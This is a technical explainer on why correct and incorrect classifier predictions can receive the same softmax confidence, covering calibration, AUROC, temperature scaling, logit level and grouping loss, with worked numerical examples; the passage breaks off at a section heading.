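# Why correct and incorrect predictions can receive the same pre-softmax score, and what the internal parts of the score reveal

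## Scores, softmax and confidence in a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, chains of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The last layer produces one number per class, called the logit or pre-softmax score, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add to one, and people commonly read the largest of these as the network's confidence that its prediction is right.

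Confidence matters because many classifiers have a fallback for when it is low. A hospital system can pass an X-ray to a doctor, and a car can rely on its other sensors. The fallback catches an error only if confidence is low, but many errors don't come with low confidence. A correct and an incorrect prediction of the same class can have almost the same logit. Researchers have studied how this happens and whether anything else inside the network distinguishes the two cases.

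### From features to a confidence score

By the time an input reaches the last layer, the earlier layers have turned it into a vector of activations, the final features f. The last layer is linear:

z = Wf + b

Here z is the list of logits, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. Each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a small image classifier with 512 final features and ten logits. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) examined larger networks, including one with 768 features and 1,000 logits.

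Three features and three classes are enough to follow the arithmetic. Suppose an image produces f = (2, 1, 0.5).

| Class | Weights | Constant | Logit | exp(logit) | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 0.5, 1 | 0 | 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 3 | 20.09 | 0.665 |
| dog | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.245 |
| fox | 0.5, −1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 2.72 | 0.090 |

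Softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which is 30.19 here. The prediction is "cat", with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.665. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed MSP as the baseline that more sophisticated confidence scores should beat. They also warned against treating MSP as a direct measure of confidence, because the exponential grows so fast that a small addition to a logit can change the probabilities a lot. For example, raising the cat logit from 3 to 4 would raise the MSP to 0.844.

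The margin and entropy are two other common summaries of the same output. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) formally define the margin as the predicted class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes, which is 3 − 2 = 1 for this image. It is computed before softmax discards some of the information in the logits. Entropy measures how widely the softmax probabilities are spread. It is the sum of −p log p over the classes, which is 0.83 here with natural logarithms. It would be zero if one class had all the probability and 1.10 if the three classes had equal shares, so high entropy means low confidence. With only two classes, MSP, margin and entropy always rank predictions in the same order of confidence. With three or more they can disagree, because MSP depends on the top probability, the margin on the top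 two logits, and entropy on the whole distribution.

A language model performs the same step with tokens as its classes. Each time it produces a token, which is a word or part of a word, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. For a question with a short list of allowed answers, the confidence can come from the probabilities of the answer tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses normalised output probabilities in this way for classification tasks, but for free text it asks the model to assess its own answer. Free text is less comparable to image classes because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, when many different answers are valid there is no single sequence whose probability one could measure.

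### Calibration and ranking are separate properties

Calibration is one of two properties one might want from a confidence score. It is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of predictions that are correct at that confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets about 80 of them right. The expected calibration error measures departures from calibration. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions in it.

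The other is failure prediction, which means ranking a model's predictions so that the correct ones come above the incorrect ones. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal case, in which every wrong prediction has lower confidence than every right one, so a single threshold can separate them.

Calibration and ranking are different properties of a classifier's confidence. Two hypothetical classifiers, A and B, give the same ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and differ only in their confidence in each answer.

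| Prediction | Outcome | Confidence of A | Confidence of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 2 | right | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.8 | 0.91 |
| 4 | right | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 5 | right | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 8 | right | 0.6 | 0.96 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.6 | 0.91 |
| 10 | right | 0.6 | 0.94 |

Classifier A has a calibration error of zero, because four of its five predictions at 0.8 confidence are right, as are three of its five at 0.6. But no threshold separates its errors from its right answers, since one error is at 0.8 and three right answers are at 0.6. Classifier B is badly overconfident. Its average confidence is 0.946 and its accuracy is 0.7, so its calibration error is about 0.25. Yet a threshold at 0.925 separates all of its errors from all of its right answers.

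The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For failure prediction, it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seven right and three wrong predictions make 21 right-wrong pairs. B scores the right prediction higher in all 21, for an AUROC of 1. A scores it higher in 8 pairs and lower in 3, and the other 10 are ties. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counts each tie as one half, as is common, which gives A an AUROC of (8 + 5)/21 = 0.62. The stricter formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts ties as zero, which would lower A's AUROC to 0.38. The choice of convention matters a lot for a score with only a few values, but little for a finely graded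 score like MSP.

A classifier that has an overall accuracy of 0.7 and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 has zero calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out.

Researchers disagree about whether a deployed system needs calibration or ranking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* calls ranking less useful for deployment, because AUROC stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that when a system only accepts or rejects predictions, its builders can choose a cut-off on held-out data, and the raw value of the score never matters. Both are right about different uses, since a doctor who reads "95% sure" needs calibration,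 while a system that decides which cases reach the doctor needs ranking. Ranking is also the property that matters for telling right predictions from wrong ones.

Discrimination is also harder to repair than calibration. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) notes that recalibration cannot improve discrimination if it acts on a single score and preserves its order. Such an adjustment could make B's scores match its accuracy, but it could not move A's score for prediction 3 below its scores for predictions 1 and 2.

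Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, a recalibration method that divides all logits by one constant chosen on held-out data. Kalita and Singh write that this improves calibration without changing the ranking of MSP. The ranking is always preserved with two classes, but it can change with more. For example, inputs with logits (4, 0, −20) and (5, 0, 0) have MSPs of 0.982 and 0.987. Dividing every logit by 2 changes the MSPs to 0.881 and 0.859, which reverses their order. The effect tends to be small in practice. When Zhu and colleagues fitted the constant on validation data for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, AUROC went from 0.908 to 0.892.

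Methods that change training can do more damage. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly softened targets, improved calibration in the same group's experiments but lowered AUROC from 0.90 to 0.81 on one CIFAR-10 network. Zhu and colleagues attribute such losses to methods that lower confidence on all predictions, including the easy, correct ones that should stand out.

### What happens when the system may abstain

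AUROC ignores how many errors the classifier makes. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a confidence method that interferes with training could raise AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added mistakes are easy to spot. The risk-coverage curve reflects accuracy as well as ranking. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk here is the error rate among them. To plot the curve, one starts at full coverage, raises the confidence threshold step by step so that the least confident predictions are rejected first, and plots the error rate of those that remain.

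For A, the tied predictions have no natural order, so the figures below give the expected error rate when ties are broken at random, which is how Gogulapati handles them.

| Share accepted | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0 |

Both curves start at 0.30 because neither model has abstained yet and both give the same answers. B's curve falls to zero at 70% coverage, which equals its accuracy. No score can do better on these answers, and *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) describes this shape as the optimal curve. After A discards half its predictions, one in five of the rest are still wrong.

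The area under the curve is the error rate averaged over every level of coverage. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses the same average for language models. Over the ten steps from one accepted prediction to ten, the average is 0.235 for A and 0.065 for B, where lower is better. A score that is the same for every prediction would give 0.30.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that this average gives too much weight to errors at the very top of the ranking. Among ten predictions, an error in first place counts in all ten error rates, beginning with 1 out of 1, and adds 0.293 to the average, while an error in last place counts only in the final rate and adds 0.01. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all predictions, accepted or not, so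 a first-place error weighs 10 times as much as a last-place one, rather than 29 times. The heavier weighting may not be a flaw for a system in which confident errors are the main danger, but it lets a few cases decide a comparison.

### Errors on familiar inputs and inputs of an unfamiliar kind

So far every input has belonged to one of the classifier's classes. An in-distribution error is a wrong answer on an input of the kind the model was trained on, such as a blurry cat that the network labels "dog". An out-of-distribution input is of a kind the model was not trained on. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier for apes and bears that receives a picture of a meerkat or a house number, so that none of its possible answers is right.

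They also describe cases in between, where the input differs from the training data but still belongs to one of the classes, such as an ape of a breed missing from the training data or a scan from a different clinic. The prediction may well be correct in these cases, so a detector that flags every unusual input would reject correct predictions along with incorrect ones.

The best rule for catching errors on in-distribution inputs differs from the best rule for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose bell-shaped distributions sit side by side on a line. In-distribution errors mostly occur in the middle, where the classes overlap and neither is very probable, so the optimal rule for catching them rejects inputs whose most probable class is not probable enough. Out-of-distribution inputs can lie anywhere that training data are rare, including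 far beyond one class on the side away from the other. A point there is further from the other class than a typical training example is, so its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.91. Real digits usually scored higher, so MSP separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90, but 0.91 would have been badly misleading as a probability of being right. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) gave a digit classifier pictures of clothing and found that its predictions had very low entropy for some of them and high entropy for some genuine digits.

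### Does the same score mean the same chance of error?

If two predictions have the same score (logit, margin or MSP), do they have the same chance of error? A single prediction is either right or wrong, so "chance" has to mean the share of errors among inputs that have the same score and some other property in common.

Calibration constrains only the average at each score, so cases with the same score can still have different true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that assigns a probability of 0.6 to a group of people. Sixty per cent of them have cancer, but the group could consist of one half in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) raises the same possibility for language models.

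The loss from lumping such cases together is called grouping loss. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the example of a yes-or-no outcome whose true probability is 0.9 for some inputs and 0.1 for others, with a classifier that always answers 0.5. If the two kinds of input are equally common, the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Its average squared error is 0.25, which splits into three parts: zero from miscalibration, 0.09 from chance that no classifier could remove, and 0.16 from grouping. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score, and recalibrating the score cannot reduce it.

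The table of ten predictions shows the problem on a small scale. A gives predictions 1 to 5 the same score, 0.8, which matches the four out of five that are right. B gives the wrong one, prediction 3, the lowest score of the five. A and B are invented, but if two real networks differed like this on many inputs, the inputs would have to contain some sign of likely error that B's score reflects and A's does not. A's layers may never have detected that sign, or it may be present in A's final features or an earlier layer without affecting the score.

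## What softmax keeps and what it discards

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same constant a to every logit multiplies every exponential by e^a, and the factor cancels:

e^(zᵢ + a) / Σ e^(zⱼ + a) = e^a e^(zᵢ) / (e^a Σ e^(zⱼ)) = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the logit pairs [20, 18] and [30, 28]. Softmax turns both pairs into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, because the logits in each pair differ by 2.

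Softmax discards only this common level. The logarithm of a class's probability equals its logit minus log Σ e^(zⱼ), which is the same number for every class, so the probabilities and that one number are enough to recover all the logits. Softmax preserves the margin, which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. But no score computed from the probabilities alone can reflect the level, as *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) points out for entropy.

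The scale of the logits, which is separate from their level, does affect the softmax output. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes their scale. For example, doubling [20, 18] to [40, 36] raises the top probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

### Logit size as strength of evidence

Ma and colleagues argue that in language models the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards, reflects how much the model has learned. When they asked LLaMA-2, an open language model, to name a president, the top candidate for the first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377, although many names would have been right. An unsolved question about the future of the universe got a very high top probability, apparently because the model had learned only one hypothesis. Probability therefore made the answer to the unsolved question look more reliable than the president's name.

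Their explanation is that tokens, unlike image classes, aren't mutually exclusive. A training example that continues with "Barack" lowers the probability of "George", and vice versa, so a model that has learned many right answers must divide its probability among them. They compare a model trained on a question three times, with answers a, b and c, to one trained on it 3,000 times with the same three answers. They expect the second model to have accumulated larger logits, even though the probabilities may be equal.

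To use this, they adapt a method from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), in which a network's outputs count as amounts of evidence. The amounts become the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities that gets narrower as its parameters grow. Ma and colleagues take the K largest logits, α₁ to α_K, as the parameters, without retraining the model, and compute two quantities:

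- Model uncertainty is K / Σ(αₖ + 1), which falls as the logits grow.
- Data uncertainty is the average entropy of probability lists drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, which is high when the top logits are similar.

A token's reliability is one divided by the product of its model uncertainty and data uncertainty. Model uncertainty is 2/40 = 0.05 for [20, 18] and 2/60 = 0.033 for [30, 28]. Data uncertainty is about 0.68 for both, so reliability is about 29 for the first pair and 44 for the second. The method separates the pairs, but it also treats 20 and 18 as nearly equal evidence, whereas softmax gives the first answer a probability of 0.88. The data uncertainty of 0.68 is close to the entropy of an even split (0.69).

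The score was tested with six LLaMA models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Each response's score was the average over its least reliable tokens. AUROC was 2.4 to 7.5 points higher than for entropy, the best competing score, and reached 0.798 against 0.725 on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Averaging over all tokens instead of the 25 least reliable cut that lead from 7.3 points to 0.3. These results used an automatic text-similarity measure to decide which answers were correct. When a language model judged the answers instead, the lead over entropy was 0.4 to 5.8 points, and on the largest LLaMA-2 a method that compares several sampled answers did equally well.

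That score mixes both uncertainties, so it can't show what the level contributes. Another experiment in the paper used model uncertainty alone to decide when the same LLaMA-2 model should add a second emotion label to a tweet. This rule scored 86.2%, against 74.9% for a rule based on entropy.

### Training does not fix the level

Classifiers and language models usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Its derivative with respect to each logit is p − y, where p is the class's probability and y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. The p's and the y's each add up to one, so the derivatives add up to zero. If the logits are [20, 18] or [30, 28] and the first answer is right, a gradient step on the logits with learning rate η raises the first by 0.12η and lowers the second by the same amount. The average therefore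 stays at 19 for the first pair and 29 for the second.

Ma and colleagues use the same algebra in the proof for their method. The correct token's logit rises by η(1 − p), where p is its probability, and every other logit falls by η times its own probability. They conclude that total evidence grows. This is true of the sum over the top K tokens, because some of the decreases happen outside the top K, but over the whole vocabulary the changes cancel exactly. Training a model on three answers 3,000 times should therefore widen the gap between the logits of those answers and the rest of the vocabulary, but softmax keeps differences between logits, including this one.

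They also rewrite cross-entropy as an evidential loss plus terms that constrain the size of the logits. Shifting every logit by the same amount changes the individual terms, but the changes cancel because the sum is still cross-entropy, which the shift doesn't affect.

In a real network the steps act on weights, so other parts of training can move the level. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in language models. Plain gradient descent leaves the average row of the last layer's weight table unchanged. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients, which varies with how common a token is. The steps then no longer cancel, and the average logit can drift, especially in long training runs with high learning rates.

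Developers often restrain this drift for numerical reasons. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) describes a common penalty on the square of log Σ e^(zⱼ), and a cap in the Gemma 2 model that keeps every logit between −30 and 30. It proposes subtracting the average row of the weight table from every row after each training step. This leaves the probabilities, loss and gradients unchanged but makes the average logit zero for every input, so that average no longer holds any information.

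*Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a logit-based score, concedes that logits behave like a measure of evidence only because of how training initialises and regularises the network. Ma and colleagues say their logit-based method fails on distilled models, which learn to copy a larger model's output probabilities.

The level can still be useful. In a model without constants in its last layer, the average logit is the average weight row multiplied by the final features, so it measures the features along one direction. That direction may be related to errors, but this has to be tested for each model. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* with a classifier for 30 spoken words. They ranked its predictions either by entropy or by total evidence, which for a softmax classifier is Σ e^(zⱼ), and rejected the least confident until 99.9% of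 the accepted ones were right. The classifier accepted and correctly labelled 88.4% of all test clips with entropy, but only 62.0% with total evidence. Adding a training penalty on evidence for wrong classes, which constrains the level, raised the total-evidence figure to 80.4%.

### Saturation and growing margins

Softmax also compresses large differences. With two classes and margin m, MSP is 1/(1 + e^(−m)).

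| Margin | MSP | Cross-entropy loss if the prediction is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

With two classes, raising the margin from 2 to 4 adds 0.10 to MSP, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 0.0003. In exact arithmetic, larger margins still give larger MSPs, so saturation does not harm the ranking. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, margins of 18 and 30 both round to an MSP of exactly 1, so the two predictions tie. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) lists ties from low-precision scores among the minor causes of poor error ranking and recommends higher precision.

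Rounding can distort the logits themselves if their level is high. Stollenwerk and colleagues take eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first class should get a probability of 0.142, but it gets 0.091 if the computer rounds 128.5 to 128. Chen and colleagues link this loss of precision to language-model training runs that look normal for a long time and then fail.

Cross-entropy pushes examples into the saturated region because its loss never reaches zero. Increasing the margin on a correctly classified example always lowers the loss further. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all its logits reduces the loss on every one of them. The push weakens as the margin grows. With two classes and a learning rate of 1, a gradient step on the logits adds 0.24 to a margin of 2 but only 0.0007 to a margin of 8. The final scale of the logits therefore depends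 on when training stops and on any penalty on large weights. New inputs get logits of a similar scale even when the prediction is wrong, which helps explain why errors can come with high confidence.

### What temperature changes

Temperature scaling uses a constant T, the temperature, to correct the scale after training. A high T pushes all the probabilities towards equality, and a T near zero pushes the top one towards 1. The predicted class never changes, so accuracy stays the same, as Guo and colleagues note.

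With two classes, temperature can't change the ranking of predictions by MSP, because 1/(1 + e^(−m/T)) rises with the margin at every temperature. With more classes, MSP is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−dⱼ/T))

where dⱼ is the gap between the top logit and the logit of rival class j. The sum depends on every rival, and two inputs' sums can change order. The table traces this for the previous section's pair of inputs, with their logits halved.

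| Logits | Sum over rivals, T = 1 | MSP, T = 1 | Sum over rivals, T = 0.5 | MSP, T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −10) | 0.135 | 0.881 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| (2.5, 0, 0) | 0.164 | 0.859 | 0.013 | 0.987 |

The first input has one serious rival, 2 below the top logit, and the second has two, each 2.5 below. At T = 1 the additional rival lowers MSP more than the extra half-point of distance raises it, so the second input scores lower. Below about T = 0.72 the distance has the larger effect and the order reverses. As the temperature approaches zero, only the closest rival counts, and MSP ranks predictions by their margin. At very high temperatures it ranks them by the average gap between the top logit and all the others. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposes using that average gap as a score.

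Changing the temperature can also break ties in maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) describes two ten-class predictions with a top probability of 0.9. The first puts the remaining 0.1 on one other class, and the second spreads it evenly over the other nine. At T = 2, their MSPs become 0.75 and 0.50. At T = 0.5, they become 0.988 and 0.999, which reverses their order.

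Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare, because two inputs' sums are equal only at isolated temperatures and for finely tuned logits. This doesn't show that swaps are rare, since a pair changes order whenever the crossing point lies between the old temperature and the new one. Their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, are better evidence. Temperature scaling clearly improved the calibration of three networks and left their error ranking largely unchanged. Still, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) warns that rescaling the logits can make a softmax-based score look better or worse at ranking errors without changing any prediction, and that no scale is the natural one to use.

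### Do raw logits rank errors better?

Two simple scores keep the level. The maximum logit is the predicted class's logit. The energy score is −log Σ e^(zⱼ), and lower energy means higher confidence. The logarithm of MSP is the sum of these two scores, and the level cancels in that sum. For the cat image with logits 3, 2 and 1, the sum is 3 − 3.408 = −0.408, so MSP is e^(−0.408) = 0.665.

A score that keeps the overall level of the logits can rate a near-tie above a clear winner. The maximum logit is far higher for (20, 19.9) than for (5, 0), but the MSP is 0.525 for the first pair and 0.993 for the second. Energy has the same problem, and a close second logit makes it worse by lowering the energy, which counts as higher confidence. This is reasonable for testing whether an input resembles any known class, but less so for testing whether the network chose the right one. Hayta and colleagues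 tested total evidence, which ranks predictions exactly as energy does, and it did much worse than entropy on familiar inputs to their speech classifier.

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019) made an early argument for using raw logits in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*. Their digit classifier was 99.65% accurate, so to get enough errors they pasted black squares onto test images and kept the ones it misclassified. When they plotted each image's lowest and highest logits, the errors were fairly well separated from correctly classified digits. The same plot with softmax probabilities showed no such separation. They then trained a small network, Introspection-Net, to predict from the logits whether a classification was correct.

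The gain over MSP was small on ordinary errors. AUROC rose from 0.863 to 0.878 for digits and from 0.676 to 0.698 for CIFAR-10. The digit result is hard to interpret because the misclassified images had black squares and the correctly classified ones did not, so the logits may partly have reflected the squares. The gains on unfamiliar inputs were far larger. AUROC rose from 0.241 to 1.000 for random noise given to the digit classifier, but Introspection-Net had trained on examples of the same kinds of noise.

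More recent work suggests that one rule for interpreting logits may not suit every class. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) plotted the logits of correct and incorrect predictions from a two-class bird classifier. Errors continued much farther from the decision boundary for one class than for the other, so the same margin meant a different chance of error depending on the predicted class. Softmax preserves this pattern because the probabilities still show both the margin and the predicted class. A separate MSP threshold for each class could therefore account for it.

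Their plot also showed a pattern that softmax does hide. Errors for one class gathered where the common level was low, and errors for the other mostly where it was high. This supports the claim that the level can carry information but contradicts the idea that a higher level always means stronger evidence. Label-smoothed networks are another exception. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) improves their error ranking by lowering confidence when the maximum logit is high.

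Liu and colleagues use these patterns to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. They learn reference points in logit space, each of which raises or lowers the estimated chance that nearby predictions are correct. On the bird data, two versions of the method missed the true accuracy by an average of 0.32 and 0.54 percentage points, compared with 0.74 for the best softmax-based method. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, the better of the two versions did worse than the best softmax-based method, missing by 6.56 points compared with 2.41.

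Using logits instead of probabilities recovers one number per input, which helps only if that number is related to the model's errors. It cannot recover anything the last layer has already lost. *UT-ACA* (2026) studied uncertain tokens in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The logit margin detected them little better than chance, while a detector trained on labelled internal activations scored 70.9% on the same accuracy measure. The labels may explain part of that difference. But different final features can produce identical logits, and no score computed from the logits can distinguish them.

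## Why a right and a wrong prediction can get the same score

Each logit is a weighted sum of the final features, and many different sets of feature values give the same sum. A prediction based on an animal's face can therefore get the same logits as one based mainly on the room behind the animal.

### Two images with the same logits

Suppose a network has only three final features, which respond to the shape of the face, the ears and an indoor background. The cat class has weights (2, 1, 1) and a constant of −1, and the dog class has weights (1, −2, 0) and a constant of 7. Image 1 produces the feature values (3, 2, 1), and image 2 produces (1, 1, 6). The table shows what each feature adds to each logit.

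| | Face shape | Ears | Background | Constant | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1, cat | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 8 |
| Image 2, cat | 2 | 1 | 6 | −1 | 8 |
| Image 1, dog | 3 | −4 | 0 | 7 | 6 |
| Image 2, dog | 1 | −2 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

Both images get a cat logit of 8, a dog logit of 6 and a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88 for "cat". Because the logits are the same, so are the margin, entropy, maximum logit and energy. But the face and ears add 8 to the cat logit for image 1 and only 3 for image 2, where the background adds 6.

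This proves that such a tie is possible, but not that predictions like the second are wrong more often. If nearly all the indoor photographs that reach this classifier show cats, the background is good evidence, and the second prediction may be as likely to be right as the first. To find out, one would have to collect many images of each kind and count the errors.

Geometrically, a logit is the length of the weight vector times the length of the feature vector times the cosine of the angle between them, plus the constant. The cat weight vector has a length of 2.45.

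| | Length of features | Cosine with cat weights | Product with 2.45 | Cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3.74 | 0.98 | 9 | 8 |
| Image 2 | 6.16 | 0.60 | 9 | 8 |

Image 1's feature vector points almost exactly along the cat weights. Image 2's feature vector points well away from them but is long enough to produce the same score.

*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) interprets the length as the strength of the features that distinguish the training classes, and the cosine as how familiar their combination is. In the networks the researchers trained, the feature vectors of most training images pointed in nearly the same direction as the weights of some class. Images from unrelated datasets tended to have shorter feature vectors and lower cosines, and both usually reduce MSP. This is one reason MSP works as well as it does on unfamiliar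 inputs. It fails when an unusual combination of features is also strong, as in image 2.

### Feature changes that leave the score alone

Subtracting image 1's features from image 2's gives (−2, −1, 5). That change adds −4 − 1 + 5 = 0 to the cat logit and −2 + 2 + 0 = 0 to the dog logit, so the last layer ignores it completely. It ignores any multiple of it as well. Every feature vector of the form

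(3 − 2t, 2 − t, 1 + 5t)

has logits of 8 and 6. Image 1 is the case t = 0 and image 2 the case t = 1. At t = 1.5 the features are (0, 0.5, 8.5), with no sign of a face at all, and "cat" still gets 0.88. Whether any real photograph would produce those features is a separate matter, since the earlier layers may never output them.

The set of vectors with the same MSP is larger. To get the margin in this example, add the first feature, three times the second, and the third, then subtract 8. Every vector whose total is 10 before the subtraction therefore has a margin of 2. One of them is (4, 1, 3), with logits of 11 and 9. The level of its logits still distinguishes it from images 1 and 2.

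The number of ignored directions in a real network depends on how many features and classes it has. Gogulapati's classifier has 512 final features and ten logits, so its features can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. A network with more classes than features may have no such directions.

### The argument from one direction in 768

Shin and Kim argue that MSP has a structural weakness even when the last layer discards no information. Their main example is ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 final features and 1,000 classes. For any one input, MSP rises fastest in a single direction in feature space, its gradient. A small step at right angles to the gradient leaves MSP unchanged to first order, meaning that any change is tiny compared with the step. The other 767 independent directions are all at right angles to the gradient, so to first order MSP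 responds to only one dimension out of 768.

The gradient is easy to write down. If class k is the prediction, with probability pₖ and weights wₖ, the gradient of MSP is

pₖ (wₖ − Σ pⱼ wⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes, including k. The direction is thus the predicted class's weights minus the average of all the weights, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. With two classes, it is the same for every input. In the cat and dog example it is always (1, 3, 1), the difference between the two weight vectors.

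With more classes, the effect of raising a feature on MSP depends on which rival classes are close. In the first section's image, the cat, dog and fox logits are 3, 2 and 1. If dog were the only close rival, raising the second feature would lower MSP, because the dog class has a larger weight on that feature than the cat class does. If fox were the only close rival, raising it would increase MSP. Here the two effects almost cancel, so the second feature hardly affects MSP. Another image with the same predicted class can have quite a different gradient.

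The argument is correct, but the figure of 767 is weaker evidence against the score than it appears. Any smooth score that gives one number per input has one gradient direction, so with 768 features it is insensitive, to first order, to the other 767 directions. This would be true even of an ideal confidence score equal to the exact chance that a prediction is right, given all 768 features. The quality of a score depends on which direction it is sensitive to at each input, and on whether the chance of error varies in the other directions.

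The information does not have to be lost in the last layer, either. Shin and Kim point out that with 768 features and 1,000 logits the last layer can have full rank, in which case different features always give different logits. Softmax then preserves the differences too, unless some change in the features would raise all 1,000 logits by the same amount. In exact arithmetic, the full list of probabilities could identify the features, and information is lost only when one keeps the largest probability and drops the other 999. This limits another claim in the same paper, that any score computed from the logits is insensitive to feature changes at right angles to the last layer's weights. Gogulapati's network allows hundreds of such changes, but a network whose last layer has this full rank allows none.

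Shin and Kim conclude from the geometry only that a signal that adds something to MSP must vary in directions other than MSP's gradient. Most of the variation in those directions may be unrelated to errors, so they use experiments to find out which of it is related.

### Equal scores with different chances of error

Suppose a classifier predicts "cat" for 1,000 images, each with a confidence of 0.88. Most of the images resemble image 1, and the rest resemble image 2. The error rates below are invented.

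| Main evidence | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face and ears | 800 | 784 | 16 | 98% |
| Background | 200 | 96 | 104 | 48% |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 120 | 88% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, because 88% of the predictions are right. But it is too low for the 800 and far too high for the 200, which contain 104 of the 120 errors. A system that could tell the groups apart could reject the 200, which would avoid 87% of the errors but also lose 11% of the right answers. A system that uses only the score must accept or reject all 1,000 together.

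Grouping loss measures this as the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score. Here it is 0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.40² = 0.04. The average squared error of the score is 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, so more than a third of that error comes from giving both groups the same score.

Grouping loss does not always lead to worse decisions. A system that accepts any prediction with at least a 40% chance of being right should accept both groups, so it loses nothing by confusing them. A system that requires 80% should accept the first group and reject the second, but it accepts both because they share a score of 0.88. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) relates this kind of loss to the cut-off, the average accuracy at a score and the variance around it. It also notes that a score has no grouping loss if only one input value can produce it. Thousands of inputs can also share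 a score without grouping loss, as long as they all have the same chance of being right.

### Measuring grouping loss

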